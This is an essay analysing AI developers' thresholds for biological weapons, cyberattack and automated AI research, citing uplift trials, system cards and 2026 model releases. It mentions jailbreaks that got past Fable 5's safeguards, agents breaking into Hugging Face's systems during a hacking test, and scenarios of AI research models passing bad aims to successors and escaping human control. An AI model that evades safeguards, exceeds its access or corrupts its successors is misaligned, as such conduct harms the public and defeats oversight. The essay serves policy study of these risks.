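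Anthropic called its lower threshold CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons and added that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The old text, read literally, could have covered a crude device that hurt a handful of people.

Google's wording has changed more. In 2025 its threshold was significant help that substantially increased the ability of a "low-resourced actor" to cause mass casualties. The threshold now also covers attackers with medium resources and refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". This makes it partly a risk threshold, because expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do. Google measures the help in "reference scenarios", and anyone checking its judgement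 would need to know what those are.

Google's new Tracked level in this area covers attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. OpenAI and Anthropic have upper thresholds for new weapons, but Google has extended its scale downwards and has no separate level for new agents. Both of Google's levels concern attackers with low to medium resources, so a model that helped only well-funded experts would seem to fall outside them.

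Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For CBRN-3, Anthropic used online resources from 2023 and imagined an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend but no specialised expertise. Amazon compares its models with whatever is publicly available at the time. A baseline that is updated as new tools come out measures marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds, but it can hide a large cumulative change. If each generation of models made an attacker 20% more capable than the one before, no single generation would look significant, but after ten the attacker would be about six times as capable. A fixed baseline captures that cumulative change, but after a few years a developer may be blocking uses of its model that any free alternative allows.

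A more basic objection is that the lower threshold may not deserve so much attention. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is plausible for chemical weapons and for biological agents that don't spread. It is much weaker for a contagious agent, because the first successful attack could start a pandemic. It also fails once anyone can download the model.

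### The upper threshold: weapons that do not exist yet

Governments have vaccines, tests and drugs for some of the best-known agents, and doctors know roughly what to expect from them. All of this preparation could fail against an agent designed from scratch. The upper threshold, for novel agents, is therefore mainly about how much harm one attack could do, while the lower threshold, for known agents, is mainly about how many people could attempt one.

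The main barrier to developing new weapons is also different. Anthropic thinks it is expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. A team with money can rent a laboratory and hire recent graduates, but it would have trouble recruiting one of these specialists, who have good reasons to refuse. If a model could do the specialist's work, any such team could go ahead. There would still be far fewer capable groups than the tens of millions of people in Amodei's estimate, but each group could do more damage.

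In March 2025, Anthropic added an upper threshold called CBRN-4 for models that could substantially improve the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. A model could cross it by designing new weapons or by "substantially accelerating existing processes". The February 2026 rewrite covered threat actors in general, and gave moderately resourced teams with expert backing as an example. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic replaced the definition with the one still in force in July.

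| Part of the threshold | February 2026 (version 3.0) | July 2026 (version 3.4) | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise | Higher |
| How much of the work | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Everything from designing the agent to spreading it | Higher |
| Who uses the model | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Probably lower |
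| Size of the harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Lower |

The phrase "functionally substitute" is the biggest change. A model that halved the time an expert team needed would surely help significantly, but the team would still need its experts. The new definition also requires that the team be able to complete the whole project with the model, whereas under the old one, help with the hardest part might have been enough.

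Two changes work in the other direction. A team with more money needs less help from the model, although recent graduates may know less than the experts behind the team in the old example. The change in the size of the harm has a clearer effect. The old wording, "far beyond" COVID-19, put the threshold well into the range between a global catastrophe and an existential one, while the new wording requires only a weapon that could cause another COVID-19.

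Anthropic said it made the change because the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes that model's abilities and risks, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It added that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one.

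That may well be true, but a later model could cross the old threshold and still fall below the new one. This possibility became important within weeks. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Mythos 5 below the upper threshold, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That is very close to "significantly help" in the old definition. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, because the old definition also required weapons far worse than COVID-19. But current models are closest to meeting the part of the threshold that became stricter.

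Under CBRN-4, a model met the threshold if it greatly accelerated an existing weapons programme. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic was unsure how much the model might accelerate weapons development by people who already had the expertise. That uncertainty matters much less under the present definition, because acceleration alone doesn't replace a specialist.

There is a reasonable case that the new text is easier to apply. The old wording was probably too vague to apply consistently, since even a good library could "significantly help" an expert team. Nobody could test whether a weapon would be far worse than COVID-19, whereas specialists can at least try to judge whether a model can do a particular specialist's work. On balance, though, the rewording seems to have raised the bar for current models and lowered it for a possible future model that could replace a specialist, but only in work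 on weapons on the scale of COVID-19.

### What uplift trials have found

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, leave others with only the internet, and compare the results. In January 2024 OpenAI published such a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Participants who had GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers on average, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

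Later trials found much larger effects on written work. In 2025 Anthropic asked participants to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon and had the plans graded. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives an average score of 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had Opus 4. After this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold, and it released the model with level-three safeguards.

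*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, from February 2026, covers a wider range of problems. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do at a computer, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also done four of the task sets without a model, and the novices with models did better than them on three.

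None of this required anyone to handle a living cell. The best evidence about laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in the same month. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet while attempting five tasks in a laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled the ordinary laboratory work involved in producing a virus. They preregistered the study, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

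The main measure was how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with a model did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

The smaller measures were more favourable to the models. People with a model did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis after the trial and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. People with a model also seemed to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

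So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. The main result therefore does not rule out that the models helped. If access to a model had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have missed the increase about seven times in ten.

The trial does undermine the idea that good written answers translate directly into laboratory ability. Novices with 2025 models could beat experts on some written problems, but most novices could not complete basic laboratory work with or without a model. An attacker would face further obstacles, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody was trying to stop the participants. But an attacker might have a year and could start again after every failure.

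Five people completed the core tasks without AI. If about one novice in 15 can do this with the internet, a proper laboratory and a few weeks, the necessary skill may be less scarce than Amodei's figure of tens of thousands implies. Or ordinary laboratory tasks may be much easier than making a weapon. Either way, it's hard to infer a thousandfold increase in the number of capable people from this trial.

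It is harder still to say what the same trial would find now, because the models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions that include images, experts score 22% on average. Anthropic reported 47% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. A model that can explain a failed experiment from a picture could help with the problems novices run into. But this is a written test, and the trial showed that such tests may reveal little about laboratory work. Anthropic is supporting longer studies of practical laboratory skill, which would be better evidence than another benchmark.

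### Where current models stand

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having crossed the lower threshold, which it calls CB-1. These include Claude Opus 5, according to its system card, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's public summary of its tests. The company took the same view of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

Anthropic treats these models as if they could help a science graduate make a weapon, but it has not shown that they could, and for obvious reasons it couldn't run that experiment. The evidence from the tests of Opus 4.8 is indirect. On two long exercises in planning work with a virus, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, the model scored 0.89 and 0.77. Anthropic concluded that the model could give specific, usable information and might save even experts substantial time, and applied its usual biological safeguards. This is compatible with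 Hong and colleagues' result, because a developer can sensibly guard a model against a possible ability long before anyone has demonstrated it.

OpenAI reached its lower threshold in much the same way. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as High in biology. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way a month later.

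Google was slightly more reserved, reporting in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level. Google sets this threshold slightly below the Critical level as an early warning, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment.

Anthropic has become steadily less sure whether its models fall below the upper threshold, which it calls CB-2. It placed Mythos Preview below the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses deserved attention. Opus 4.8 was weaker overall, so Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, with no new uplift trial. By June, the decision on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, again places the model below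 the threshold, with some uncertainty.

In one of Anthropic's automated tests, a model had to work out what made some genetic sequences effective and design better ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished measurements of the sequences, so a model couldn't have memorised the answer. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people with skills in both biology and machine learning. Mythos Preview's best design scored 11.2, against 10.1 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers this ability necessary for designing new agents but far from sufficient, since a weapon would also have to work outside a computer.

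The newest of these models is Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, is the same model with strong biological safeguards, and biomedical research organisations can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the upper threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

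Simple arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose that developing a new weapon takes six independent stages, and that successive models have a 50%, then a 70%, then a 90% chance of getting each stage right. The chance of getting all six right rises from under 2% to 12% and then to 53%. Steady progress on each stage can therefore produce a sudden jump in overall success, and a company that tested only the whole process would have little warning. Testing the stages separately would give more warning, provided that the testers know which stages matter and can score them. Sequence design is fairly easy to score, but scientific judgement, which was a large part of what Mythos Preview lacked, is not.

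## Cyberattack: strict precautions without a claim of existential danger

A model's hacking ability is easier to test than its ability to help make biological weapons. A tester can copy a real program onto an isolated computer, ask the model to break into it and see whether the attack works. This gives developers fairly direct evidence of what their models can do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back because of such evidence, and neither justified this by saying that hacking could end humanity.

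### Large losses that people can repair

Cybercrime may already cost about $500 billion a year, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to secure important software. AI could make attacks more frequent and more destructive. Views on Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time, as described in Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, range from the belief that it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to the belief that it could do almost nothing that small, freely available models couldn't already do.

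Even the highest of these estimates falls far short of extinction. A cyberattack could kill people, for example by cutting power to hospitals, but it would leave most buildings, machines and skilled workers intact. Engineers could restore many systems from backups and rebuild others. The more plausible routes from hacking to an existential catastrophe also involve something else, such as the theft of a far more dangerous model.

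Defenders can use the same ability. A company can use a model to attack its own software before release, and one fix then protects everyone who installs it. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it recommends a level of security meant mainly to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model, so it thinks the benefit of stronger security probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation.

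That advantage depends on defenders being quick. Attackers often study a published fix to learn what the flaw was. Suppose they need 25 days to turn that knowledge into a working attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the fix. The hospital is exposed for five days. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29. (The figures are only illustrative.)

### The published thresholds

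| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI | Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal |
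| Google | Cyber uplift level 1, a Critical Capability Level | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic | None | – |

OpenAI describes tasks that a tester could set, although people could disagree about how many systems count as "many". Google describes the resulting harm, as it does for biological weapons. To turn that description into a test, Google DeepMind studied past high-impact attacks with experts, who estimated what each step had cost and how much AI might reduce that cost.

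This method shows where further progress would matter. If finding a flaw makes up half the cost of an attack and a model makes that step 90% cheaper, the whole attack becomes 45% cheaper. More progress on that step can save at most another 5% of the original cost. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that, by this kind of assessment, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's early-warning level for cyberattack but not the Critical level.

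The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) described an emerging industry consensus on core cyber thresholds. Anthropic, a member of the forum, set four thresholds in its July policy, but none is for cyberattack. In 2024 it listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and mentioned tiered access as a possible response.

The omission may follow from Anthropic's high threshold for "catastrophic" in the policy, which a cyberattack that cost $50 billion might not meet. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) uses the same word for a successful attack on its partners' code, and estimates that a major attack on most of those partners could affect more than 100 million people.

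### April: a model for defenders only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In the preceding weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. These included flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws, and wrote many of the programs that exploit them, without human guidance.

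Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

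Anthropic attributed the restriction to the model's large increase in capabilities and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz compared the case with GPT-2, the language model OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 out of general caution. He argued that Anthropic had a more concrete reason, because a public release would have given anyone with a credit card unknown ways to break into nearly all of the world's software.

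The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. But the simulated networks were small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the attack.

Some security professionals were unimpressed. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes one person with early access to the model as saying that AI had already been finding more bugs than they could handle "for months if not years". This is only partly reassuring, since attackers can use bugs that defenders have no time to fix.

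### June: a public version

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. It said a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now strong enough.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first released only to Glasswing partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5 users' requests. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they also catch some harmless requests.

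Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour, and found none. But the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale.

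Two days after the release, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it (turning it into a working attack). Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

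Epoch was less sure about the practical gain in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on finding flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. In curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before, which may have left little to find.

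Epoch thought the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Both could matter a good deal. For example, if checking a report takes two hours, a team needs 20 hours to find each real flaw when one report in ten is real, but only four hours when half are.

The Frontier Model Forum denied that there had been a sudden jump. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best models would score 87% on a test of software engineering by early 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. That test doesn't measure hacking directly, so Epoch's index seems the better guide. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, argued that the response should depend on how capable the model is and where the trend is heading, regardless of its lead over other models. A capability threshold works the same way. The size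 of the jump mainly affects how long a restriction can help, because other developers will catch up sooner if the lead is small.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify some software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code to demonstrate an attack.

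According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

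### August and September: OpenAI reaches Critical

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Without waiting to confirm the rating, it paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

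On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. Astra had also gained full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relied on further layers of monitoring to catch requests the model didn't refuse.

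Both companies therefore give the public a restricted version and approved defenders a less restricted one. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it.

### December: weaknesses in cryptography

Finding a software flaw early usually helps because somebody can fix it. A flaw in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, can be much harder to fix because many systems may have to replace the method.

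In July, researchers using Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both attacks and noted that neither currently affected any system in use.

The companies handled the next discoveries differently. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they had used and the exact dates of the discoveries.

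The two companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, but only partly explained why. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, so a replacement already exists. The companies had also restricted access to their findings. Both planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

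The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three US federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Both assessments could be true if few people can exploit the weaknesses now but more will be able to later. If the weaknesses affect encryption, new standards also won't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and can decrypt later.

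The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (July 2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already replacing its old ones. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

### Judgement without a threshold

Anthropic's decision in April is good evidence that a company can take strict precautions without a threshold. Anthropic gave up two months of sales of its best model because of a danger it could describe, without having to claim that humanity's survival was at stake. The cryptography findings are further evidence, because a mathematical weakness doesn't clearly fit either of OpenAI's conditions for Critical. If both companies had waited for a rule that covered such a weakness, they might have published too much.

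OpenAI's threshold also required judgement. The company itself decided whether Astra was Critical and whether its safeguards were sufficient. It had rated earlier models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Mythos Preview, as Anthropic described it, might well have met OpenAI's definition of Critical in April, but no outside body was responsible for deciding whether it did.

Still, the threshold had some effect. Outsiders could see in advance which ability OpenAI considered most serious, and the threshold covered work inside the company as well as release. That probably helps explain why OpenAI paused internal work on suspicion alone. The threshold may not be the only reason, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test.

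Anthropic has handled the end of restrictions less well. Within a week of saying that nobody had good enough safeguards, the company released a model with safeguards it considered sufficient. It may have been right, and it published a good deal of evidence for them. But it had never stated what would count as enough, so nobody could check whether it had lowered its standard.

Commercial pressure makes this more worrying, because a company that can restrict a model on its own judgement can also choose to release it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to convince investors that they were growing fast, while assuring governments that their models were safe.

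Written rules don't help if a company fails to follow them. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required by their RSP* argues that Anthropic did not follow its own policy, which requires a risk discussion whenever the company deploys a significantly more capable model. The dispute is partly about timing, since some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

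One company's restraint also doesn't bind anyone else. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. Amodei has used the case to argue for compulsory testing, and Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

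On balance, the lack of a cyber threshold did little harm in April, because Anthropic chose strict precautions anyway, but it mattered more when Anthropic chose to relax them in June. A threshold that only described a dangerous level of hacking ability would not have constrained the June decision. Anthropic would have had to state in April what its safeguards must achieve before it could sell the model to the public, such as how many hours of expert attack they must withstand.

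## Automated AI research and loss of control: the steps nearest to existential danger

AI companies want models that can write code, run experiments and suggest better ways to train the next model. Although a model that speeds up AI research in this way is not a weapon, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have thresholds for this ability because it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner.

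Loss of control means AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can't stop or correct them. It is closely tied to automated research, since a model that does AI research helps build its own successors.

### Why speed is dangerous

Suppose, for illustration, that at the present pace of progress, models will be able to replace a world-leading weapons specialist in four years, and that governments need three years to prepare. Governments will be ready with a year to spare. If AI doubles the pace, models will have this ability in two years, a year before governments are ready, so the danger is greater even though the weapon is no worse.

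AI could speed up the preparations as well. A company could put its best models to work on safety research, which would probably help. But some preparations, such as clinical trials, new factories and legislation, take a fixed amount of time however clever the planners are. The same is true of checks inside a company. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the pace of progress doubled, a six-month gap would contain a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

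The other concern is that as models take over research, they write more of the code that trains later models and do more of the analysis that people use to judge whether those models are safe. A model with bad aims could pass them on without anybody noticing. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. If that process ended in systems that nobody could resist, it could cause an existential catastrophe. The companies' thresholds are meant to come earlier, while people are still in charge.

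### How Anthropic's threshold changed

| Version of the policy | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compress two years of AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that overall AI progress must double, and not just researchers' productivity |
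| 3.4, July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress |

The two thresholds of 2025 were far apart. An entry-level researcher mostly carries out other people's ideas, so a company could automate that job without moving much faster. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic had in mind two years of progress in a single year, measured at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold implied roughly thousandfold growth in one year (35 × 35 = 1,225).

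The February 2026 rewrite kept something like the upper threshold but dropped the lower one, which was a useful warning because a company might automate junior research well before its overall progress doubles. Anthropic seems to see the problem, and in the July policy it acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder safeguards.

There are two ways to meet the July version. The first is that Anthropic's models could do the work of its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That pace must also be double the fastest Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute,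 must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

### What doubled progress requires

In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a company that, in an ordinary year, trains its best model with three times as much compute as the year before and makes its training methods three times as efficient. Together, these gains increase effective compute ninefold. Two such years increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving 81-fold growth in one year. Growing 18-fold in a year would be only about 30% faster than the ordinary rate, because growth compounds.

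Doubling the researchers' output would achieve much less. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that better methods are only one of the two things that make models more capable. The other is compute. In Anthropic's example, if compute still grows only threefold in a year, the methods have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient. Methods normally become three times as efficient each year, so the company must fit three years of improvements (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) into one.

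The second step is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra makes the simple assumption that research labour and compute for experiments matter about equally. If the compute for experiments doesn't change, this gives

speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour)

To triple the speed, labour has to increase ninefold.

By the same formula, if AI doubles the researchers' output, methods improve √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. After a year they are about 4.7 times as efficient, instead of 3 times. With threefold growth in compute, effective compute grows about 14-fold, which is about 20% faster than the old rate. A company could therefore truthfully report that its researchers get twice as much done and still be far from the threshold.

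Cotra's own estimate is that the labour needed at the start of such a doubling is four to nine times the old amount. She raises this to perhaps ten because a company that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster, and has to work harder to keep its pace. She calls this figure very uncertain, and a different assumption about experiments would change it a lot.

The July policy also excludes cases where AI only keeps progress steady, because it requires a speedup over both past progress and the progress expected without AI. Suppose that good ideas are getting harder to find and that, without AI, Anthropic's progress would fall to half its former speed. If AI makes up the loss, the pace is double what the company would expect without AI, but no faster than in the past.

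This makes sense if the danger is that new abilities will arrive before society is ready, because a steady pace leaves society as much time to prepare as before. But the company in the example depends heavily on AI for its research, and its staff may understand less and less of the work. The research threshold would not measure that dependence.

### OpenAI's and Google's versions

| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
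|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or one model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Acceleration level 1: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Automation level 1: the model could fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

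OpenAI's lower threshold, High, is based on labour. Giving every researcher an assistant would roughly double the workforce, but by Cotra's formula that might speed up overall progress by only a fifth. OpenAI would therefore reach High long before it reached Anthropic's threshold.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is further away. Its example is the step from the model o1 to o3 completed in four weeks, which implies that the step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Doubling that pace, which would be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, would cut the step to ten weeks. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for several months, and by then the company might have built several more generations of models. The alternative condition, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but it is harder to test.

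A company whose progress had doubled would probably have reached Google's acceleration level, but Google could argue otherwise because it gives no figure for "substantially". Google's upper level resembles the first route in Anthropic's policy, except that it concerns any one team rather than the whole research staff.

### Early evidence from inside Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

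Most of the other figures from that period concern labour. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He estimated that coding agents had still made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

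In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its own AI R&D work, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This figure is useful for tracking a trend, but it can't show whether the company has reached the threshold, because the pace of research could double with people still leading all the work, or fail to double even with AI leading a quarter of it.

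### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic's August Risk Report came closer to measuring the pace itself. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differ. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

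The public version described the factor of 1.97 as "less than two", which is accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording matters because the whole decision depends on whether the number is above or below two, and 1.97 is so close that the true value could be above it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

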